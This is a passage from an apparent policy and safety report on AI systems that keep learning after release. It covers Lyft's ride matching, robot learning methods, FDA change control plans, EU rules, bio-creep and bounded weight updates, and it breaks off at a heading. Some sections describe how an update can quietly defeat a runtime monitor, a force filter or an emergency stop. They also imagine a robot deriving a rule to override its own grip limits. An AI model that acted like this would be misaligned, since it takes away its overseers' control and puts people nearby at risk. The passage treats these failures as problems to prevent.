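*V*(*s*) ← *V*(*s*) + *α*(*r* + *γ*^*d* *V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*))

Here *r* is the fare, *s*′ is the driver's situation at the destination, *d* is the length of the trip, *γ* discounts later earnings and *α* sets the speed of learning. Suppose a driver in Oakland at 7 am can expect to earn $225 and gets a $45 trip to San Francisco, where a driver can expect to earn another $200. Ignoring the discount, the fare and expected later earnings total $245, which is $20 more than the estimate for Oakland. If *α* is 0.1, that estimate rises by a tenth of the difference, to $227.

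Lyft tested the algorithm by switching it on and off for a month everywhere it operated. It couldn't try the algorithm on only half of its users, because a better spread of drivers across a city would have affected the other half too. With the algorithm on, the share of requests for which Lyft found no driver fell by 13%, and cancellations by riders fell by 3%. Using internal models, Lyft estimated the extra revenue at more than $30 million a year.

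The experiment can't separate the benefit of learning in use, which Behdin and colleagues credit for these gains, from the benefit of planning ahead. Lyft compared the new algorithm with one that ignored where a trip would leave the driver. A forward-looking algorithm retrained every night might have produced much of the improvement.

The better evidence for real-time learning comes from Miami. On New Year's Eve, demand rose, drivers were scarce, and the algorithm's estimates climbed above the previous week's. They came back down several days later. A model updated weekly would probably have missed most of this rise and fall.

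Lyft also kept the learned part simple. Azagirre and colleagues considered deep neural networks too opaque for such a critical real-time component, so they chose a method whose estimates engineers can plot on a map. An early version still overlooked some details of the market and recommended poor matches in a significant number of cases.

### What the successes share

Mistakes usually do little harm at either company. A bad suggestion from Tab distracts a programmer for a moment, and a bad match makes a rider wait longer. Composer can do more damage because it runs commands, but a person oversees its work. Feedback is also fast. Tab's users accept or reject a suggestion almost at once, and Composer usually gets a response within an hour. Both companies can also undo a bad update centrally, and Lyft showed how easy that was by turning its algorithm off and on for a month. Azagirre and colleagues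 wrote that companies mostly limited this kind of learning to games, simulations and relatively low-risk uses.

Tab also has the advantage of more data. It handles about 25 million requests in an hour and a half, while a household robot that does 200 tasks a day would need more than 340 years to do as many. Some lessons, such as the layout of a flat, take far less experience, but Jackson and colleagues found the reward from live use so noisy that they need large batches of data to make progress.

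If a skill takes 25 million tasks to learn, learning it separately in each home is impractical. Ten thousand robots could complete that many tasks in 12.5 days, but they would have to send their experience to the maker, who could then test the update before sending it back.

### Machines that can injure

Rolling back a robot's update cannot undo a broken hip. Injuries are also rare, so a robot may get no feedback about a dangerous habit until someone is hurt. Suppose the household robot earns a higher reward for each task if it moves faster, but the extra speed causes an injury once in 50,000 tasks. At 200 tasks a day, every reward would favour speed for an average of 250 days before the first injury.

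Behdin and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, noting that a Roomba vacuum cleaner can get detailed feedback in a factory but only sporadic feedback in a home, and that a failing sensor can corrupt what a system learns. They limit their argument to systems with a reward signal that people can trust. A home robot may have such a signal for how much dirt it picks up, but it has none for how close it came to hurting a child. Their argument for learning in use therefore doesn't cover the behaviour that matters most for safety.

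A locked version of a system needs an expiry date, because the maker of a dangerous machine can't rely indefinitely on tests from before its release. The maker has to look for signs that the machine's performance is declining and release tested updates fast enough to keep up, which is easier where regulators approve planned changes in advance. If the maker can't keep up, it may have to restrict what the machine does or withdraw it from use.

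General updates work less well when a change affects only one machine. Behdin and colleagues describe an industrial arm that repeats the same task while its joints wear and its accuracy drifts. Two arms of the same model may wear differently, so an update that corrects one could make the other worse. To keep both accurate, the maker needs a way to adjust each arm on site.

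## Robots that learn where they work

Joint wear is one of many differences that a maker can't train a robot for in advance. A home robot also encounters furniture and objects that weren't in its training data, and if it was trained in simulation, real objects slip, bend and stick differently from the simulated ones. Such differences reduce performance more when they occur together. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that use learned models, cites a test of five models on 20 tasks. Changing one condition at a time cut the models' success by 30% to 50%, and changing several together cut it by at least 75%.

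The gap between simulation and reality can be just as large. The survey describes a robotic hand that learned to turn a Rubik's cube in simulations with widely varying physics. On a real cube that needed 15 turns, it succeeded in six of ten attempts when sensors measured the angles of the cube's faces, and in two of ten when it estimated the angles from camera images.

Learning on site could close these gaps, but it requires physical trial and error. A robot improves by trying variations on what it already does, and some of them will be worse. A bad attempt can break a glass or hit someone. Even small changes can matter, because a moving arm's energy rises with the square of its speed, so an arm that learns to move 20% faster hits with 44% more energy.

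### Adapting with fixed weights

Some adjustment on site needs no change to the weights. Rapid Motor Adaptation (RMA), a method from 2021 for four-legged robots, uses two networks that engineers train in simulation. One learns to walk while it receives a summary of the current conditions, which the simulator knows exactly. The other learns to estimate that summary from the robot's recent movements and commands, because a real robot can't look up how slippery the floor is. If *x* is what the robot senses and *z* is the estimate, then:

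*z* = *φ*(recent movements and commands)

action = *π*(*x*, *z*)

Gao and colleagues explain that on a real robot only *z* changes, while the weights of *φ* and *π* stay as they were in simulation. The robot can adjust on board, without a release, to rough ground, a heavier load or worn parts. When it puts the load down, the estimate changes back. RMA therefore falls outside continual learning as usually defined, and premise 2 of the argument for locking doesn't apply to it, since use produces no new versions. The maker can test the two networks across the whole range of estimates before selling the robot.

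The estimate can still be wrong, because different conditions can produce identical movements. Suppose the household robot commands a push of 10 newtons and a box on a nearly frictionless floor accelerates at 4 metres per second squared. The box could weigh 2.5 kg and the motor be healthy, or the box could weigh 2 kg and the motor be worn, delivering only 80% of each command. If the robot wrongly concludes that its motor is worn, it will command 25% more force than it needs. When it next tries to push a vase with 2 newtons, the most the vase can safely take, it will apply 2.5.

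Engineers can also use real experience when training robots in simulation. A method called SimOpt compares real trials with simulated ones and adjusts the simulator's physics before further training. Another approach mixes real demonstrations with simulated practice, and the survey reports that this raised the average success rate on six real tasks from 45% to 83%. Both produce a new policy (the network that chooses the robot's actions) that a maker can test before any customer's robot runs it.

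None of this helps much when the robot lacks the skill altogether, since a better estimate of friction, for example, won't teach it to fold a shirt.

### How π∗0.6 learned from its own attempts

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, describe a robot model that improved at household and factory tasks by practising them. They work at Physical Intelligence, a company that develops AI models for robots. Their model, π∗0.6 ("pi star 0.6"), takes in camera images and an instruction such as "make me an espresso" and sends out motor commands 50 times a second. The company first trained it on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many kinds of robot, then on demonstrations of one particular task. After that, it improved the model in rounds:

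1. Robots attempt the task with fixed weights. In some attempts, an operator takes over by remote control to correct a mistake.
2. People label each attempt as a success or a failure.
3. A second network, called the value function, learns from these records to predict how many steps the robot still needs to finish.
4. The company retrains the robot model on all the records so far, with a mark on each action that shows whether it helped.

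The mark depends on the action's advantage, which compares what happened with what the value function expected. Every step costs one point and a failed attempt costs a large penalty. If *V* is the predicted total from a given moment on, the advantage over the next *N* steps is:

advantage = points over *N* steps + *V*(after) − *V*(before)

Suppose a robot is folding a shirt and the value function predicts 100 more steps, so *V* is −100. Twenty steps later, the shirt is nearly flat and *V* is −70. The advantage is −20 − 70 + 100 = 10, so the robot is ten steps ahead of the prediction. If a sleeve has tangled instead and *V* is −95, the advantage is −15. Actions whose advantage is above a set threshold are marked positive and the rest negative, except that an operator's corrections are always marked positive. The model learns from both kinds of action, and in use it is instructed to produce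 positive ones.

Practice more than doubled the number of successful tasks per hour for espresso and for a varied pile of laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. Robots folding T-shirts and shorts became 50% more productive after two rounds of 300 attempts each, with no operator corrections. In another test, the robots had to fold one T-shirt with its collar facing up, starting from a position that had often led the earlier model to fold it wrongly. They succeeded 97% of the time after two rounds of 600 attempts each. So 1,200 attempts can be enough to remove most of a specific fault, which is encouraging for correcting unsafe behavior such as pulling lamps off tables.

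Progress was less even for cardboard boxes. Each round used 600 attempts without help and 360 with operators ready to step in. After the first round, the robots succeeded more often but finished fewer boxes per hour, so a maker that released every update automatically would have sent out a slower version. The second round doubled their output.

The model changed only when the company retrained it between rounds, so the company controlled every update. *Physical AI* (2026), a second survey with the same title as the one by Gao and colleagues, points out that this arrangement leaves room for independent tests before each new version goes into use. But Amin and colleagues chose it "out of convenience", and they call updating in real time a promising direction for future work. They did not give safety as a reason, so a later system could drop the pause between rounds as soon as engineers find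 a convenient way to do so.

They also start each round from the original pre-trained model instead of the latest version, because they found that this helped to avoid drift over several rounds. Under the drift bound described earlier, 30 updates of size *e* could add up to 30*e*. With their method, the 30th version is only one retraining away from the original, although that one step may be large. However, the old records remain in the training data, so if people labelled a rough but successful attempt as a success in the first round, it will still influence the model in the tenth.

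The scoring is the weakest part from a safety point of view. It rewards finishing quickly but doesn't measure how hard a gripper pressed or how close an arm came to somebody's face. The human labels cover some of this, since an attempt at making espresso fails if the robot spills the coffee. But a person judging by eye can't see excessive force that leaves no mark. The training robots were also pairs of arms fixed in place, which makes trial and error less dangerous than it would be with a robot that moves around a family's kitchen.

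A success rate of about 90% would be poor for a home robot, because one that does 200 tasks a day would fail about 20 times. Most failures with the boxes were timeouts, though, so the failure rate can't be used to estimate the accident rate.

Testing whether an update improves performance is practical. Gao and colleagues calculate that it takes about 356 trials of each version to distinguish a success rate of 60% from one of 70%. They also describe an automated test station that ran about 850 trials a day of a robot opening or closing a drawer, with three human interventions in 24 hours. At that rate, the comparison would take less than a day. Ruling out rare injuries would take far longer, as the calculations for premise 1 showed.

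### What customers' robots contribute

Once trained, π∗0.6 folded unfamiliar laundry for more than two hours without interruption in a home that was also new to it. Physical Intelligence reports that there were 50 new items. The test measured skills the model had already learned, so it provides little evidence about the safety of learning in a home.

Commercial robots contribute to training, but the companies involved pool the data and train centrally. In February 2026, Physical Intelligence published results from partners including Weave, which makes laundry-folding robots and reports shipping to new customers every week. The companies report that missed grasps fell by 42% and human interventions by 50% when Physical Intelligence added data from Weave's robots to the early training of its model. These results suggest that customers can benefit from field experience without owning a robot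 that updates its own model, as long as data from robots in use goes back to the developer.

The research project Learning While Deploying shortens the cycle. Sixteen two-armed robots collect experience while people correct them. Each round updates one shared model, which is then sent back to all sixteen robots. This is fleet learning, and whether it is also gated depends on what happens between training and redeployment. Gao and colleagues conclude that every round needs a check that the robots have kept their earlier skills.

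They also recommend a second check on each robot before the new version becomes active. Robots may differ in their grippers, sensors or control software, so a version that passes on the company's test robot can be wrong for one in a customer's kitchen. Each robot should keep running its current version until the new one passes this check.

### Safeguards that an update can void

Makers of robots that learn usually surround the learned part with fixed safeguards, such as a runtime monitor or an emergency stop. An update to the learned part can make these safeguards useless even though they haven't changed themselves. The survey *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) points out that evidence gathered for one configuration of a robot doesn't automatically hold after a material change. A change in the learned policy can be material for a safeguard that nobody thought to test again.

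Gao and colleagues describe Sentinel, a monitor that watches for erratic movement by comparing the robot's successive plans and treating inconsistency between them as a warning. Suppose a similar monitor gives each run a score and raises an alarm above 16. Normal runs average 10 and failing runs average 20, and each group's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. The monitor would miss 2.3% of failing runs and raise a false alarm in about 0.1% of normal ones.

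Now an update makes the robot move more smoothly, which lowers every score by 6. Failing runs now average 14, so the monitor misses 84% of them. Its false alarms also almost disappear, so an engineer who looks only at the alarm log may think the monitor has improved.

A change in grip stiffness can defeat a different safeguard. Suppose a safety filter prevents the household robot from closing its fingers more than 5 mm past the point where they touch an object. At the original stiffness, the gripper presses with 0.4 newtons for each millimetre, so a glass gets at most 2 newtons. The robot then learns from handling heavy boxes that a stiffer grip slips less, and it raises the stiffness to 1 newton per millimetre. The same command now squeezes the glass with 5 newtons. The filter still enforces the 5 mm limit, but it doesn't limit force. Gao and colleagues are particularly concerned about learned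 changes in stiffness because they can affect safety even when the structure of the controller stays the same.

An emergency stop can fail in a similar way. Suppose the robot brakes whenever a person is within 30 cm. It takes 0.1 seconds to react and then slows by 1 metre per second every second. At 0.5 metres per second, it needs 17.5 cm to stop. If it learns to move at 0.8 metres per second, it needs 40 cm, so it will hit someone who is standing still.

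Stopping a robot may also become unsafe as it learns new tasks. A robot that freezes in mid-stride can fall over, and cutting the power can make it drop what it is holding. A stop that was safe while the robot carried cushions may be dangerous once it has learned to carry a full kettle.

Some safeguards are more likely to keep working after an update because they limit the harmful quantity directly. A force sensor that triggers at 2 newtons protects the glass at any stiffness, and a hard speed limit outside the learned policy keeps the stopping distance within 30 cm. The maker still has to test how the parts work together. Gao and colleagues want release tests to run the new policy with its monitor, filter and fallback under the changed conditions.

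The same dependence complicates going back to an earlier version. If engineers adjusted the monitor for the new policy, restoring only the old weights leaves the robot with a policy and a monitor that don't match. A full rollback has to restore the configuration that worked with the old weights, and even that may not bring back the old behaviour if the robot has since worn down or received new parts.

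A robot can derive an unsafe rule from harmless memories. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governable Individuals*, imagine a robot that notices a glass shelf bending and makes a note to grip lower. If the robot later condenses its notes into general rules, it might produce a rule to override its grip limits when it is unsure. Existing controls could miss this step. An operator may have granted permissions when the robot had fewer skills, and no review is required when it gains more. A cryptographic fingerprint of the weights stops matching after the first update in the field.

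The proposed remedy separates what a robot can learn from what it may do. At deployment, the operator sets a fixed list of the robot's tasks, prohibitions, permissions and permitted bodies. A gate outside the learned model then checks the effect of every action against the list. The robot can learn freely within these limits, but widening them requires the operator's signature.

This would stop the robot from giving itself permission to ignore grip limits, if the gate can predict what an action will do. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on that check being sound, and that checking open-ended actions is still an unsolved problem. In the stiffness example, the gate would have to predict the force on the glass, because the commanded distance is unchanged. Qin and colleagues have built a system that implements much of the proposal, and they disclose this interest.

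### What the rules require

The main safety standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218:2025, has one part for the robots and another for the installations that use them. ISO 13482, from 2014, covers personal-care robots. Such standards deal with physical hazards, like collisions, and with safety measures, like emergency stops. They are useful for learning robots because a limit on contact force applies whatever the robot has learned. But a maker has to show that the complete robot meets the standards under its actual operating conditions, and learning can change how the robot operates. If an update makes the robot faster, the maker needs to check the stopping distance again.

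The EU's Machinery Regulation, due to apply from January 2027, deals with learning more directly by setting rules for machines with "self-evolving behaviour". Before selling such a machine, the manufacturer must assess the foreseeable hazards from the way it is meant to evolve. The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and range of movement, and people must be able to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe. If a self-evolving system based on machine learning performs a safety function, an independent body must take part in the assessment.

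The requirement for an independent assessment probably wouldn't apply to the household robot if it learns how to grip but relies on a fixed filter for safety, because the component that performs the safety function doesn't evolve. Yet the stiffness example shows that learning elsewhere in the robot can defeat a fixed filter. The manufacturer would have to catch the problem in its own hazard assessment.

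The US military has a stricter rule for autonomous weapons. Under the 2023 version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, a weapon system must be tested and evaluated again if the way it operates changes, including through machine learning. The tests have to confirm that it has kept its safety features and still works as intended. A weapon that changed itself every night could hardly comply, because each change would require another round of tests, so in practice the rule favours gated updates. Retesting the whole system directly addresses the problem of voided safeguards, though the rule doesn't apply to home robots.

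### Limiting autonomy by how a robot learns

*ARC* (Eide and Holt, September 2026) proposes letting robots learn on site but giving them less freedom to act alone. Its scheme, Autonomous Robotics Compliance, has three layers: tests of the AI model, certification of the complete robot, and permission for one robot to do one type of task at one site. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. It comes from Wybe Labs, a company that developed two of the three layers and so has an interest in their adoption.

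The permission layer grades autonomy from A0, where a person controls the robot remotely, to A5, where it works without supervision or set limits. No robot can currently qualify for A5. The way a robot learns sets a ceiling:

| How the robot learns | Highest autonomy allowed |
|---|---|
| Not at all (frozen) | A4: limited high autonomy |
| Gated updates | A4: limited high autonomy |
| On-site learning | A3: conditional autonomy |
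| Fleet learning | A2: supervised task autonomy, unless each site gates the updates |

This scheme gives frozen robots and robots with gated updates the same ceiling, which fits the argument for locking. A robot running π∗0.6 could reach A4 if its maker tested each version before release. The sixteen robots in Learning While Deploying would stay at A2 unless each site approved its updates. The ceilings are coarse, though, because they depend on how updates reach the robot, regardless of which part of it learns. A robot that learns only which room to clean first gets the same ceiling as one that learns how hard to grip.

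A robot that physically assists people can't go above A2 and needs live supervision, however it learns. A robot's permission is automatically suspended if the robot causes a minor injury or a near miss, and ends if it causes an injury that needs treatment.

Robots start with provisional permission and must qualify for full permission through supervised work. For a robot working near residents in a care home at level A3, Eide and Holt suggest at least 400 hours with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, or one in 400 hours. They describe these thresholds as proposals without empirical validation. The test is also weak, because a robot that needs interventions twice as often as the limit allows would still average only two in 400 hours. If interventions occur independently, its chance of having at most one, and so passing this part of the test, is *e*^−2 × (1 + 2), or about 41%.

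The record is even less informative for a robot that learns on site. A robot that works eight hours a day takes 50 days to reach 400 hours, and if it updates every night, those hours are spread over about 50 versions. The scheme partly allows for this by continuing to monitor the robot and lowering it one autonomy level if it no longer meets the conditions. This limits how long a bad change can last, but the monitoring detects the change only after the robot has performed badly.

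Homes would be the hardest place to apply the scheme. Eide and Holt don't count evidence from factories or care homes towards permission in a private household. This would affect products such as NEO, a two-legged home robot that 1X Technologies is already shipping. Eide and Holt give no separate threshold for homes. If the 400 hours applied there, a robot working two hours a day would need 200 days of supervision in each home for each type of task.

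## Learning within approved limits

Eide and Holt's scheme lets a robot learn on site but restricts how much it may do alone. A maker can instead restrict the learning, so that the product changes after release only in ways that somebody approved beforehand. This is a middle ground between locked systems and systems that learn freely. A regulator can approve the procedure for making later changes, engineers can limit which numbers the system may change and how far, and a fixed monitor can check every action, whatever the system has learned. One product can combine these methods.

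### Predetermined change control plans

For years, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved medical software only if its algorithms were locked. A maker had to apply again to make a significant improvement. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) point out in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* that updating a drug or a traditional device is often difficult anyway, but updating software is fast and easy.

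A predetermined change control plan lets a manufacturer request permission for future changes to a product in its first application to sell it. The FDA proposed the idea in April 2019, and Congress wrote it into law in December 2022. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that a plan for an AI product have three parts. The agency reissued this guidance on 18 August 2025, according to National Law Review. The FDA Group, a consulting firm, reports that the update removed references to the Biden administration's AI policy. The three recommended parts stayed the same.

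In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a program in an intensive care unit monitors patients' heart rhythm, blood pressure and oxygen, and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Its maker wants to reduce false alarms.

The first part, the description of modifications, lists the planned changes, in this case retraining the model on more data. The maker also has to state how often it expects to update the product, and whether all hospitals will get the same version or each will get its own. The FDA recommends listing only a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test.

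The second part, the modification protocol, explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. The test data must be separate from the training data and should generally come from different hospitals. In the example, false alarms have to fall significantly, while sensitivity (the share of unstable patients that the program detects) has to stay within an agreed margin of the original product's. If an update fails and the maker can't resolve the failure, the maker must record the result and hold the update back. Baumhardt (2025) notes in *Small Change* that the maker may test again if the cause had nothing to do with the plan.

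The third part, the impact assessment, weighs the benefits and risks. Baumhardt lists what it should cover, including how changes affect one another and what they do together. The GPT-4o update shows why this is useful, since each of its changes had looked beneficial to OpenAI on its own.

If the update passes, the maker can release it without a new application. But the maker can't claim that the retrained program predicts instability before it begins, even if it can, because the plan contained no method for testing predictions. In another example, skin-lesion software may run on new smartphones whose cameras meet the plan's specifications, but not on a thermal camera. The maker also can't turn it into an app for patients if the FDA authorised it for doctors.

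Even a change listed in the plan falls outside it if the maker departs from the protocol, for instance by using a different standard to judge which answers are correct. A product that deviates from its plan is generally "adulterated and misbranded" legally, so the FDA can seek its seizure or a court order against it. These consequences come from statute, although the FDA describes its guidance as non-binding.

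For most products, a plan is a way to get gated updates approved in advance. The guidance also covers software that changes itself automatically, which the FDA calls "continuous learning". The FDA is willing to consider plans for this software, but it expects them to be more complex and suggests that makers limit what the automatic updates may do. It encourages makers to discuss these limits with its reviewers before applying. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that this individual advice could be inconsistent between makers. The firm also doubts that a plan will always save time, because preparing one takes substantial work.

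### A dispute about locking by default

In *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine*, published in *Science*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2019) objected to the FDA's 2019 proposal, arguing that regulators should put more effort into monitoring products in use and less into planning for future versions. In a press release republished by Technology Networks as *Keeping Algorithms on Lockdown*, they warned that "subtle, often unrecognized parametric updates or new types of data" could cause large and costly mistakes. Locking an algorithm prevents such updates but doesn't stop new types of data from reaching the product.

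The four hospital systems that Kopanitsa followed lost performance even though nobody changed their settings. A plan for approved changes covers only those that its maker thought of.

But monitoring can reveal a fault only after patients have been exposed to it, sometimes long after. Feng and colleagues describe a blood test for early cancer whose results researchers check against doctors' diagnoses over the following 30 months. If an update made the test miss more cancers, its maker might need that long to be sure. Testing the update on stored samples before release is much faster here than waiting for patients to fall ill. The FDA asks for both kinds of check in its guidance. A maker's plan should also describe how it will monitor the product and whether it can restore an earlier version.

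### The EU's rules on systems that keep learning

The EU's AI Act also lets providers plan changes in advance. High-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, need a conformity assessment, which checks that they meet the Act's requirements. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment whenever someone substantially modifies the system. For systems that continue to learn, a change doesn't count as substantial if the provider determined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation.

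Article 15(4) requires providers to eliminate the risk of feedback loops or reduce it as far as possible, and to take suitable measures against any loops that remain. In a feedback loop, a system's biased outputs influence the inputs it later learns from. Suppose a hiring program rates graduates of one college slightly too low. The company hires fewer of them, so the program's new training data includes fewer who succeeded in the job, and the program lowers their ratings further. Tests under a change plan could miss the problem, because the same loop can distort the records the provider uses to check each update.

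The FDA reviews the plan before the product goes on sale, whereas under the European AI Act the provider of a hiring program normally carries out the conformity assessment itself. The two articles also leave out details that the FDA asks for, such as which earlier versions a provider should use for comparison. As with gradual drift, it is unclear whether a provider could simply write in its documentation that the program "will adapt to each customer".

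Neither article binds providers yet. An amending law, the digital omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). These rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products other EU safety laws cover. The Machinery Regulation's requirements for self-evolving machines are due to apply sooner, in January 2027.

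### Bio-creep

A sound procedure for approving single updates can still let a product get steadily worse. Suppose a program detects 95% of patients who have a disease, and its plan allows each new version's detection rate to be at most one percentage point lower than the last. The maker accepts a one-point loss each time because the update has another benefit, such as fewer false alarms. The second version detects 94%, the third 93%, and after ten updates the rate is 85%. Every update met the rule, but the program now misses 150 of every 1,000 patients with the disease, up from 50.

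This is the worst case of the drift bound, in which every step is in the harmful direction. Medical researchers call it bio-creep and first described it in non-inferiority trials, which test whether a new drug is not much worse than an existing one. If each new drug only has to come close to the previous one, the standard can slip a little with every trial.

A developer can cause bio-creep without bad intentions. Feng and colleagues note that a maker may want a cheaper product that uses fewer measurements, or may repeatedly fit its models too closely to the training data. They also mention companies that have changed products for financial reasons, for instance because competitors struggle to compare their own products with one that keeps changing.

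Researchers simulated a program that sorts patients into sick and healthy to see which approval rules prevent the problem. They measured the share of sick patients it correctly identified (sensitivity) and the share of healthy patients it correctly cleared (specificity). An update had to improve at least one of these measures and could worsen the other by up to five percentage points.

In one simulation, each proposed version of a program was 2.5 points worse at either detecting sick patients or clearing healthy ones, and 1.25 points better at the other. The measure that got worse alternated with each update. Any one of these updates looks like an acceptable trade, but after two of them the program is 1.25 points worse on both measures.

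A rule that compared each update only with the last approved version let sensitivity fall from 78.8% in the original version to 71.5%. Comparing each update with the original prevented most of this decline. But if the program improves greatly over several years, later updates could lose nearly all of that improvement and still pass, because they are compared only with the original.

The FDA recommends comparing each update with both the original and the last version. This would have stopped the decline from 95% to 85%, but it would not stop every decline. Suppose a program starts at 90%, improves to 96% and then loses one point with each of seven updates. It ends at 89%, yet no version was more than one point below either its predecessor or the original.

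Feng and colleagues tested a stricter rule that compares each update with every version approved so far. In the example, it would allow the program to fall from 96% to 95%, but no further. Running many tests also makes a wrong approval more likely. If a single test wrongly approves a harmful update 5% of the time, a maker that submits 20 harmful updates has a 64% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.95^20). The rule limits these mistakes with an error budget. Each test uses part of the budget, and the maker gets that part back only after a set period. Over any such period, the expected number of bad approvals stays below 0.2.

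A variant gives the maker extra budget whenever a new version proves clearly better than the previous best. It produced similar results in most of the simulations. The table shows the program's sensitivity under the other rules.

| Approval rule | Final sensitivity, proposals slowly get worse (%) | Final sensitivity, proposals rise and fall (%) | Average sensitivity, every proposal is a large improvement (%) |
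|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | No better than guessing | 71.1 | 79.0 |
| Compare with last version | 71.5 | 80.1 | 77.1 |
| Compare with original | 77.9 | 74.9 | 77.9 |
| Compare with all approved versions, with error budget | 77.8 | 79.9 | 75.3 |
| Never update | 78.8 | 69.7 | 68.2 |

No rule was best in all three cases. The strict rule came close to the best result in the first two, but in the third it lost almost four points of average sensitivity because it delayed approval of good updates. That loss seems acceptable for a product that can hurt people, since its maker rarely knows beforehand which case applies.

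However, the strict rule failed in a further simulation where conditions kept changing. Each proposed version was worse than the current one on average but looked better at certain times. The rule approved some of these versions at the wrong moment, and average sensitivity was 68.7%, compared with 71.2% for the original program without updates. This is a serious limitation because changing conditions are the main reason to let a product learn. Feng and colleagues recommend using the rule only after checking that the ranking of versions stays reasonably constant.

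They also concede that the rule can't control errors indefinitely without holding back many good updates. They suggest having experts review the product thoroughly every couple of years and letting an automatic rule approve updates in between. Their results come entirely from simulations, so they provide little evidence of how often bio-creep happens in real products.

US law offers some protection against bio-creep between products. Many new devices reach the market because the FDA finds them equivalent to an earlier device. If the earlier device has a change plan, the FDA must compare the new device with the version it authorised before any changes were made under the plan. But once the FDA clears a changed version in a later application, it can compare new devices with that version instead.

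### An insulin pump that learns its wearer's doses

Some products, such as the iLet insulin pump from the US company Beta Bionics, avoid frequent approvals by learning only a few numbers. People with type 1 diabetes make almost no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. Too little insulin damages the body over time, while too much can cause a seizure or unconsciousness within hours.

The iLet insulin pump needs only the wearer's body weight to start, while most pumps need a doctor or the wearer to enter many settings. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every five minutes, and the pump calculates how much insulin to give. It keeps adapting the background dose, the size of its corrections and the doses for meals. The wearer doesn't count carbohydrates, but announces whether a meal is their usual size, larger or smaller, and the pump gradually learns how much insulin the wearer's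 usual breakfast requires.

The iLet insulin pump learns while in use, but only within a narrow range. The maker fixes the rules that turn glucose readings into doses and the rules by which the pump adapts. The wearer can choose among a few glucose targets but can't add a new way to calculate doses.

The Bionic Pancreas Research Group tested the iLet in *Multicenter, Randomized Trial of a Bionic Pancreas in Type 1 Diabetes*, published in 2022. For 13 weeks, 219 people aged 6 to 79 used the iLet, while 107 continued their usual insulin treatment with a glucose sensor. The main measure was glycated haemoglobin, which reflects average glucose over about three months. It fell from 7.9% to 7.3% with the iLet and stayed at 7.7% in the comparison group. After statistical adjustment, the difference was half a percentage point in the iLet's favour. Both groups spent similarly little time with very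 low glucose.

Severe episodes of low glucose occurred 17.7 times per 100 person-years with the iLet and 10.8 times with usual treatment. These rates represent about ten episodes in the iLet group and three in the other, so the difference could easily be due to chance, but the trial was too small to rule out a real increase. The FDA cleared the iLet in May 2023 for people aged six and over.

The trial is a rare example of testing a learning process instead of one version of a system. By the end, each of the 219 pumps had learned its own doses, so the results are evidence of how the learning rule works in many different bodies. Testing it this way was practical because the pump learns few numbers and gets feedback within hours. Household robots that could learn any movement would differ far more from one another, so a trial in 219 homes would provide much less evidence about how the next robot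 would behave.

But the trial compared the iLet with usual treatment, not with an iLet that had stopped adapting, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from continued learning. Thirteen weeks is also too short to detect a slow drift in the doses. Limits on what a pump can learn don't guarantee that it learns the right thing. If its tube leaks, glucose rises because the insulin isn't reaching the body. A badly designed learning pump could raise its estimate of how much insulin the wearer needs, then give too much once someone replaces the tube.

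### Weight changes that leave the released file intact

A language model has billions of weights, so nobody can list safe values for each one by hand. *In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a limit based on how makers compress models. To save memory, a maker may round each weight to one of 16 values. Suppose three neighboring values are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and the file stores a weight as 0.2. Any number between 0.15 and 0.25 would round to 0.2. In-cell learning lets the weight move anywhere inside this interval, which the paper calls a cell. If training moves the weight to 0.24, the model behaves differently, but rounding the weight again gives back 0.2. The other weights in the file also round back to their stored values.

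The method writes each working weight as:

*w* = *ŵ* + *M* tanh(*z*)

Here *ŵ* is the stored value, *M* is the farthest the weight may move from it, and *z* is what training adjusts. Since tanh(*z*) always lies between −1 and 1, a weight with *ŵ* = 0.2 and *M* = 0.05 stays between 0.15 and 0.25 however long the training lasts. The changes go into a separate file, and the operator can undo them by subtracting them from the weights.

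Liu and colleagues divide their argument into eight steps and prove one of them, that training can't push a weight out of its cell. The proof holds only if the computer stores numbers precisely enough, which a script can check beforehand. In two stress tests, however, one weight in 1.4 billion left its cell at the sixth consecutive update. This didn't happen when the update schedule included periodically making a new compressed file.

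Six links rest on measurements:

- The cells contain settings at which the model still works well.
- A computer can check the limit on every weight. In one series, all 6.9 billion constrained weights rounded back correctly after each of six updates.
- The cells have room for new knowledge. Published models learned between 83% and 99% of a collection of real facts.
- The models can use what they learn, for example by combining facts from separate sentences.
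- The operator can roughly estimate how much room is left. In several experiments, the limit for the whole run of updates, including the first task, worked out at about 2.3 to 3.4 times what the first task added.
- When the room runs out, the operator can compress the updated model into a new file and continue.

The eighth link is open. The paper also presents changing a model's behavior and letting the model keep improving itself as future possibilities rather than results.

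The proof doesn't establish that the updated model is safe. One failed training run left every weight inside its cell, yet the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was about 2.1 million, compared with between 11 and 29 for the released model. Liu and colleagues therefore don't claim that the original tests still apply after an update. The operator can always recover the tested model, which is useful for repairs, but has to test the updated one separately.

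Forgetting also remains a problem. After five later updates, one model kept only 19.3% of what it had learned from its first task. When it also practised on samples from earlier tasks, it kept 84.8%. In a series of six tasks on a larger model, this practice preserved nearly everything, but the model learned about half as much from the last task as from the first.

The new files show something like bio-creep. Each time the researchers compressed an updated model into a new file, its average score on general tests fell by about 0.8 points. A single loss was too small to distinguish from chance, but the score fell in all five measured events. If the losses continued at that rate, ten new files would lower the score by about eight points, and an operator who tested each file only against its predecessor might never notice.

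### Checking every action

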